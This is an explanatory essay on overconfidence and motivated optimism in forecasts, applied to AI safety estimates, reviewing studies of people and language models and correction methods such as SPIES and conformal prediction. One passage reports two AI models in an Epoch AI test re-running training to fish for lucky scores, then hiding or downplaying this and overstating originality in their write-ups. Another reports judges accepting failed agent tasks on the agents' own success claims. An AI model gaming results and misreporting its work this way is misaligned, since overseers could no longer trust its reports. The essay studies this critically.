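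Some apparent optimism is only a stock answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small Qwen model succeeded on 20.1% of simulated household tasks. When the researchers set it to choose its most probable wording, it estimated its chance of success at exactly 50% at the start of all 64 tasks. That looks about 30 points too high, but the same answer would have looked 30 points too low if the model had been able to do the tasks 80% of the time.

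Models also judge work that isn't their own too favourably. *OSReward* (2026) tested models as judges of whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. The judges wrongly accepted failed attempts about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones, and the ratio was still about two to one for the strongest judges. They relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they often accepted failed attempts that ended with a claim of success. A judge can therefore be biased towards success because it relies on biased evidence, regardless of any preference it has about the outcome.

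### Overstated research results

Agents also write reports, and a favourable report may not reflect what the agent "believes". *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a better way of training models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

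Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also overstated in their write-ups how original their methods were.

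This is closer to marketing than to sincere optimism, because the notes were more candid than the write-ups. Owen and Bye think the models were probably exploiting the scoring system, but they don't rule out confusion. Either way, a 90% range in the agent's write-up would be a poor guide to its uncertainty.

Picking the best run also narrows the apparent uncertainty. Suppose ten runs of a method differ only by chance, following a bell curve. The best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. If an agent repeats this many times and keeps the best of each ten, the kept scores will vary about 40% less than single runs. A range based on them would be both too high and too narrow. An agent aiming for low scores would keep the worst run each time, making the range just as narrow but too low. An agent with no preferred result would have no reason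 to discard any runs.

Selective reporting is therefore a plausible way for a preference to narrow a reported range, in people as well as in models. A researcher with the full record of runs could easily detect it by recalculating the range from all the runs. Epoch AI's test showed selective reporting, but it wasn't designed to measure stated ranges, so it doesn't show whether they narrowed.

### Changing what a model should prefer

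*Context Over Content* (2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on models' preferences. The researchers had models judge 1,520 fixed responses and changed only one sentence in the prompt, about the consequences. The judges were more lenient when the prompt described consequences, and their written reasoning never mentioned that sentence. The responses were identical, so their quality can't explain the change.

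This shows that stakes can change a model's judgement without appearing in its explanation, which is worrying for anyone who relies on models to check safety tests. It is weaker evidence that the models had a motive. If a motive caused the errors, they should reverse when the preferred outcome does, but the judges became more lenient even when the sentence described a reward (deployment). Mentioning any consequences may make models more generous. The judges also gave verdicts rather than uncertainty ranges.

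No published experiment appears to have tested whether motivated optimism narrows the ranges that language models report. Such a test would change which outcome a model should prefer and record the width of its intervals. Researchers could easily run one by showing a model the same set of responses in every run and asking for a 90% range for the share that human graders would accept. A sentence added to the prompt would make a high share the preferable outcome in some runs and a low share in others. Runs with a neutral sentence of the same length would provide the control group described at the start.

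### How training could produce both errors

Even if models are both too optimistic and too certain, the optimism may not have caused the certainty, since post-training could produce each separately.

There is good evidence that post-training increases certainty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and chat versions of their six open models on multiple-choice questions. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7. They cite two explanations, neither of which depends on whether an answer is good news. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, often score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that training on people's preferences makes a model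 give too little weight to alternatives to the preferred answer.

Training could cause a favourable lean if people give higher ratings to encouraging answers, or if agents earn rewards for appearing to have finished a task. *OptimismBench* suggests, as a hypothesis, that the Llama and Qwen families differ because Llama's training put more weight on helpfulness and Qwen's on truthfulness. It is also uncertain whether the families differ in optimism, since Skew doesn't measure it.

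In the formula from the theory section, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, so two rewards that add together multiply the probability by two factors. For example, if a base model gives favourable estimates half the time and narrow ranges half the time, with no link between them, separate rewards could triple the odds of a favourable estimate and, independently, those of a narrow range.

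| Answer | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable estimate, narrow range | 25% | 56% |
| Favourable estimate, wide range | 25% | 19% |
| Unfavourable estimate, narrow range | 25% | 19% |
| Unfavourable estimate, wide range | 25% | 6% |

The trained model's ranges are equally likely to be narrow whether its estimates are favourable or unfavourable, at 75% in both cases. Someone who compared the two models might still conclude that optimism had narrowed the ranges, because answers that are both favourable and narrow are more than twice as common in the trained model.

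Optimism and narrow ranges would be linked if training rewarded confidence more for good news. Suppose people especially like confident good news, and this doubles the weight of favourable answers with narrow ranges. Narrow ranges would then accompany 86% of favourable estimates but still only 75% of unfavourable ones. Researchers could look for this by giving a reward model four answers to the same question (favourable and unfavourable, each with a narrow and a wide range) and comparing the scores. If a narrow range raises the score more when the estimate is favourable, training is encouraging models to give narrower ranges with favourable estimates, even if nobody intended it.

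## Trials of methods for correcting ranges

A range can be too narrow or in the wrong place, and most methods correct only one of these errors, so the choice of method depends on which error the range has. Experience alone does little to widen narrow ranges. Finance chiefs widened theirs by only about 2 percentage points after an outcome fell outside them. Psychologists have had more success by changing how they ask people for a range.

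### Asking for each bound separately

People usually give both ends of a range at once, but in 2004 the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked for them separately. People gave one number that they thought had a 90% chance of being below the truth, and another that they thought had a 90% chance of being above it. Together, the two numbers form an 80% interval. According to an essay that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote, such intervals contained the truth 57% of the time, compared with 39% when people gave a single range.

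Soll and Klayman suggested that each question prompts a fresh search of memory. That fits the naïve sampling theory, since two small samples will usually cover a wider range than one.

Asking for the two ends of a range separately doesn't always make the range more likely to contain the true value. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010, *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*) asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead, both as a 90% range and as two separate bounds. The separate bounds were further apart on average (33°F against 24°F), but both methods captured the actual temperature 73.8% of the time. A few people gave extremely wide bounds, which raised the average width without adding many hits.

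### Spreading probability over every outcome

Haran and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). The forecaster sees the whole scale of possible answers, divided into bins such as 50–59°F and 60–69°F, and assigns each bin a probability. The probabilities must add up to 100%. A computer then builds a 90% interval by starting from the most likely bin and adding neighbouring bins until the total reaches 90%. The forecaster never has to name a bound, and sees even the extreme outcomes on the screen.

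In all three of their experiments, these intervals contained the truth more often than ranges that people gave directly.

| What people estimated | People | Coverage of direct 90% ranges | Coverage of 90% SPIES intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

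The Washington result is limited evidence because only 24 people gave direct ranges, seven of which contained the actual temperature. Everyone in the temperature experiments was also forecasting nearly the same number, so one unusual month could have made most of the ranges miss. The experiment with presidents is the strongest of the three. It had 16 different answers spread over a century, and the SPIES intervals were 36 years wide, compared with 18 for the direct ranges.

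SPIES addresses only the width of a range. The midpoints of its intervals were no closer to the truth than those of direct ranges in any of the experiments. A developer who is too hopeful about a failure rate would probably give a wider range with SPIES, but one still centred on too low a number.

The bins themselves may account for some of the extra width. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins assigned probability to an average of 6.4 of them, while people who saw ten larger bins used 4.2. The additional bins used by the first group didn't make up for their smaller size, so that group's intervals were narrower. Someone who designs a form for safety estimates can therefore make the ranges wider or narrower just by changing the size of the bins.

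Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, raised the more serious objection that people may feel obliged to put a few per cent in every bin, including bins they consider impossible. This would widen their intervals without changing what they believe. Hu and Simmons tested this in ten preregistered studies in which people predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Only some participants filled in the bins, but all of them then answered the same questions about how sure they were of their best guess.

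The intervals from the bins were wider again in most of the studies that compared them, but people usually became *more* confident in their best guess, the opposite of what Hu and Simmons had expected. In two studies of basketball scores, filling in the bins raised people's stated chance of being within five points by just over 5 percentage points, compared with only making a prediction. People in every condition were overconfident, and filling in the bins didn't make their predictions more accurate.

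They traced the increase to assigning probabilities. People's confidence rose when they ticked the bins that might contain the answer and then assigned probabilities, but not when they only ticked the bins. Spreading 100% over nine bins leaves most of them with very little, which may reassure people that their favourite was right.

A customer who sees only the range is better off with SPIES, since the range will contain the truth more often. But SPIES may leave the developer's own managers, who decide whether to release the model, surer that it is safe. In one of the football studies, the width of people's ranges hardly predicted whether they would bet on their forecast (correlations of −0.05 for direct ranges and −0.11 for SPIES), which is further evidence that the width of a range is only loosely related to how certain people feel.

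Haran and colleagues also reported that SPIES had a lasting benefit. People who had used it for eight presidents gave direct ranges for the next eight that were a third wider than those of people who hadn't (20.8 years against 15.6). Hu and Simmons could not replicate this effect, so a single training session may not have a lasting effect.

### Listing what is unknown

A method that takes less effort is to ask forecasters what they don't know. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) had 254 people answer eight four-option general-knowledge questions and state how likely they were to be right. One group first wrote down two pieces of missing information that would help settle each question. Another group listed reasons why an option they had rejected might be correct, the traditional advice for reducing overconfidence.

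Without any prompt, people's confidence exceeded their share of correct answers by 23.5 percentage points. Listing unknowns reduced the gap to 15.5 points. Lower confidence accounted for only 4.3 points of that reduction. The other 3.7 came from an increase in correct answers that was small enough to be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 250 participants answered ten questions normally, then ten more with a prompt to list either unknowns or reasons for the other option. Listing unknowns reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 0.8, entirely because confidence fell. Listing reasons for the other option reduced it from 4.5 points to 3.4. The unknowns prompt lowered confidence more, but the difference between the two prompts' effects on the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

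The method's best feature is that it seems to work mainly where people are overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 15.3 points to 6.8 on subjects where they were overconfident, such as the calories in food, but barely changed where they were well calibrated or underconfident. An instruction to be less confident would presumably have lowered confidence on every subject.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions, which do not separate overestimation from overprecision, so nobody can tell which error the prompt corrected. Walters and colleagues suggest that the prompt might also help with intervals, but they did not test this.

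The prompt suits AI safety because it could remind developers of the differences between tests and real use that a benchmark's error bars leave out. It can't help with a danger that nobody on the team would think of, and Walters and colleagues point out that it depends on forecasters knowing enough to recognise what is missing.

### Moving a biased centre

None of these methods reliably shifts an estimate that is too hopeful. The best-known method that does is reference-class forecasting, in which the forecaster collects similar projects that have finished, works out how far each one's outcome differed from its original estimate, and applies those differences to the new estimate.

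Suppose a team's last ten projects took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.6 times as long as it had estimated. The median ratio is 1.25, so the method corrects a new estimate of 100 hours to 125. It can also use the same ten ratios to correct the range. If the new project is like the old ones, there is a 9 in 11 chance (82%) that its ratio will fall between the lowest and highest of these, which gives a range of 90 to 260 hours.

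*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports experiments that bear on the centre of a range. Students usually predicted that they would finish their work sooner than they did, but this optimism disappeared when the researchers had them relate their past experience of similar tasks to the present one. This is a mild version of reference-class forecasting, so the result is encouraging. It concerns predicted finishing times, though, and doesn't show whether ranges would improve too.

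The same paper tested people with no stake in the outcome. Observers who predicted when other students would finish were too pessimistic. They made more use of the students' past records but didn't know what the students knew about their own plans. Replacing the forecaster with an outsider therefore removes wishful thinking but also loses some of the forecaster's knowledge.

Independent forecasters aren't necessarily pessimistic, either. The outside experts in METR's first trial were even more optimistic than the programmers, perhaps because they used earlier experiments on artificial coding tasks as their reference class. A hopeful AI developer can easily choose a flattering reference class, because it is rarely obvious which earlier models and tests resemble the new system.

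McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, show another drawback of replacing experts with outsiders. They asked information technology professionals and university students for ranges about the technology industry and about the students' university. People answering questions in their own field centred their ranges closer to the truth but also made them narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts' and novices' ranges contained the truth about equally often. An outsider's wider range may only compensate for a less accurate estimate.

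Researchers have tried both warnings and outside information with language models. The warning in *OptimismBench* lowered GPT-5.4's estimates by a few points. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* describes a small experiment in which four models could search the web before estimating population statistics. Searching gives a model access to reference classes, but the model still has to pick the right one, and in this experiment searching made the estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled, while GPT-5.2's fell by about half, though that improvement could be due to chance.

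### Conformal prediction

Statisticians can also correct a range after the forecaster has given it. Conformal prediction uses a record of past ranges and outcomes to calculate how much to widen the next range. *LLMs are Overconfident* uses split conformal prediction, which sets the correction on one set of questions and tests it on another.

Suppose a developer gives 80% ranges for the failure rates of five models and then tests the models. The error score for each range is how far the actual rate fell outside it. If the actual rate fell inside, the score is the negative of its distance to the nearer bound.

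| Range given | Actual failure rate | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 4% | 1 |
| 2% to 5% | 3.5% | −1.5 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 3% to 6% | 8% | 2 |
| 1% to 4% | 3.8% | −0.2 |

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sort the scores from lowest to highest: −1.5, −0.2, 0.5, 1, 2.
2. For n past scores and a requested coverage of 1 − α, calculate k = (1 − α)(n + 1) and round up. Here that is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which rounds up to 5.
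3. Take the kth score, which is 2, and move both bounds of the next range outwards by that amount.

If the developer's next range is 3% to 5%, the corrected range is 1% to 7%. If the past ranges had been too wide, the chosen score would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed the next range.

If the sixth forecast is no different in kind from the first five, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six. It has a one-in-six chance of being the largest, so the corrected range has at least a five-in-six chance (83%) of containing the truth. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution and however badly the developer judged the original ranges.

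Five past errors are too few for a 90% range, because the formula gives k = 6, meaning the sixth-smallest error. A forecaster needs at least nine past errors for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

### Results for language models

The researchers set the correction using 500 of FermiEval's estimation questions and tested it on another 500. The corrected ranges contained the true answer about as often as requested, whereas the models' original 99% ranges contained it only 65% of the time.

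The corrected ranges also had better Winkler scores. Averaged over three models, the score fell by 25% for 90% ranges, 28% for 95% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. The paper's headline figure of 54% matches GPT-4o-mini's result for 99% ranges, where its score fell from 238 to 109.

A score of 109 is still very poor. If 1% of the corrected ranges missed, then either the average range was more than 35 powers of ten wide or the misses were off by more than 35 powers of ten on average. A range that wide for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania could contain the true number and still be useless. One reason for the poor score may be that the method widens every range by the same number of powers of ten, so a few absurd answers to hard questions also widen the ranges for easy ones.

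*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* uses a version that avoids this. It divides each error by the width of the model's original range, then uses a suitable value of that ratio to scale new ranges. A range that was twice as wide as another stays twice as wide, so the correction preserves any information in the widths about which questions were harder. The original 95% ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time. After the correction, the ranges contained it close to 95% of the time for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and subject.

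These corrections rested on very little data. Each subject had 100 questions, and the researchers used 30% of the answers to set the correction. With 30 past errors and 95% coverage, the formula picks the largest error, so the worst answer determined the width of all the other ranges in its group. The researchers flagged groups with fewer than 15 past errors as too small, but a 95% guarantee needs at least 19.

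### When the centre is wrong

Both versions can reach the right coverage by widening the range around an optimistic estimate, without correcting the estimate.

If a range is centred on the wrong value, widening it without moving the centre makes it wider than necessary. The hopeful forecaster from the first section centres the range on 110, when the correct interval is 100 ± 16.4. To contain the truth 90% of the time, that range has to be 110 ± 22.8, or 87.2 to 132.8. This is 39% wider than the correct interval, and most of the extra width covers high values that hardly ever occur.

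Something similar happens in the made-up safety record. All three misses were above the range, which suggests that the developer's estimates were too low. The algorithm still lowered the bottom of the next range from 3% to 1%, which allowed for the model being safer than the developer had hoped.

Adjusting the two bounds separately solves this problem. The forecaster keeps one list of how far the truth fell below the lower bound and another of how far it rose above the upper bound, using negative numbers when the truth didn't cross the bound. The forecaster then moves each bound so that only 5% of cases fall beyond it. With enough past cases, the hopeful forecaster's bounds would both move down by 10, giving the correct interval of 83.6 to 116.4. Correcting each side to 5% needs at least 19 past cases, while a shared correction needs nine.

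The health questions in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* are a real example of a biased centre. The models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Because the method always centres the corrected range on the estimate, a range around 18% has to extend below zero to reach 40%, although quantities such as the share of people who smoke cannot be negative. Correcting each bound separately would have raised the upper bound and left the lower one roughly where it was.

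### Neutral questions and safety questions

Conformal prediction works only if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that nobody could tell from the errors which case was new. Using a model's errors on thousands of trivia questions to correct its safety estimates could fail for two reasons.

Overprecision depends on the subject. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges missed far more often on population statistics than on news forecasts, so a correction based on the news questions would have been much too small for the statistics. The trials of conformal prediction corrected ranges using past errors from the same set of questions they tested, so they don't show how well a correction works on other kinds of questions.

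A correction based on neutral questions can also fail when the forecaster has a stake in the answer. Suppose a forecaster's ranges on neutral questions are half as wide as they should be, so the correction doubles them. On a safety question, hope shifts the estimate by half a standard deviation and narrows the range by a further 30%. After doubling, the range is still off-centre and 30% too narrow, so it will contain the truth only 69% of the time, even though the forecaster can cite a statistical guarantee of 90%.

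A developer could correct its ranges using errors from past forecasts in which it had the same stake. If it had recorded a range before each of its last 19 safety tests, while hoping for a low failure rate each time, the errors would already include the effect of that hope. No one would need to know whether motivated optimism, habit or poor memory had caused the errors for the correction to work. The developer would need to publish or register every range in advance, because leaving out a few embarrassing ones would invalidate the calculation.

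Even a perfect record of this kind would cover only test results, because developers rarely learn the failure rate in real use precisely enough to score a forecast of it. With hardly any past errors to learn from, corrections to the ranges for real-use failure rates will probably have to rely mostly on prompts about unknowns and on outside reviewers.

### Training on interval scores

Developers could also train a model to give better ranges by rewarding it for a good Winkler score. Because the score is proper, the model would do best by reporting the interval that its evidence supports. Training on a proper score has worked for single probabilities. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded models for both correct answers and well-judged confidence, which improved calibration without making the answers less accurate. The method may not work as well for ranges, since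 a model often expresses different levels of certainty in the two formats.

Other rewards could interfere, and the mathematics shows how. Take a 90% interval and suppose that human graders also like good news, which adds b points to the reward for each unit that the middle of the range moves up. For b below 2, the best strategy is then to leave

5% × (1 + b/2) of the probability below the range and 5% × (1 − b/2) above it.

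The two shares still add up to 10%, so the preference for good news moves the range without reducing its coverage. With b = 1, the range in the bell-curve example is 85.6 to 119.6, which is higher and very slightly wider than the honest range.

Graders who prefer narrow ranges, as the software managers did, have a different effect. If they add one point for each unit of width the model removes, the model's best strategy is to leave a 10% chance that the truth falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above. Its "90%" range will then contain the truth 80% of the time. A developer who wants well-calibrated ranges should therefore worry more about graders who reward precision than about graders who reward optimism, although either would distort the forecast.

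The Winkler score combines errors in a range's centre and width, so a team that tries this kind of training should report the two errors separately, before and after training.

### Has any method changed both errors?

If one cause makes forecasts both too hopeful and too narrow, removing it should improve both the centre and the width of the ranges. In the trials, usually only one of them changed. SPIES, for example, widened people's ranges but did not make the midpoints more accurate.

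In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2023), Soll, Palley and colleagues asked people to spread probability over possible answers to questions such as how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to commute. Some people learned the median or the most common category, which helped them put their probability in the right place but made no difference to how widely they spread it.

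In an experiment with 672 people, Soll and colleagues found that telling people the most common category improved their calibration without changing how widely they spread their probability. The researchers scored how tightly people bunched their probability from 0 (an even spread) to 1 (everything in one category), and measured overprecision as the excess over what people's accuracy justified. The hint reduced this excess from 0.230 to 0.159 in the first half of the experiment and from 0.220 to 0.132 in the second. Between 30% and 40% of the apparent overprecision therefore disappeared because people's estimates were better centred. People who lost the hint halfway through didn't spread their probability more widely to allow for knowing less.

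Some protocols for consulting experts ask for the bounds before the best estimate. This order is meant to improve the estimate by making people consider extremes first, and to improve the range by stopping them from anchoring on the estimate. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested the order in three experiments. The order had no significant overall effect on the accuracy of the best estimate in eight of nine tests, and it didn't change the calibration of the ranges.

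These results fit the idea that a range's centre and width have separate causes, but they are weak evidence against hope narrowing ranges. Nobody in these trials stood to gain from a particular commute time or temperature in Pittsburgh. If hope narrows ranges only when people prefer an outcome, the methods would have had no such narrowing to correct.

Reference-class forecasting is the method most likely to change both errors in people with a stake, but even a success would be hard to interpret. Looking back at old projects reveals how much they varied as well as how late they were, so people might widen their ranges because they had learned about that variation. Soll and colleagues recommend thinking in reference classes because it reveals this variation, but they didn't test it.

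Removing people's financial stake in the results would be a cleaner intervention. Researchers could pay people a bonus for low failure rates while they forecast the results of one set of safety tests, then pay them a flat fee for forecasting a second set of equal difficulty. A control group would receive the flat fee throughout, to account for practice. The switch gives people no new information about the tests. If their estimates rose and their ranges widened by more than the higher estimates could explain, hope would be the common cause of the earlier low estimates and narrow ranges.
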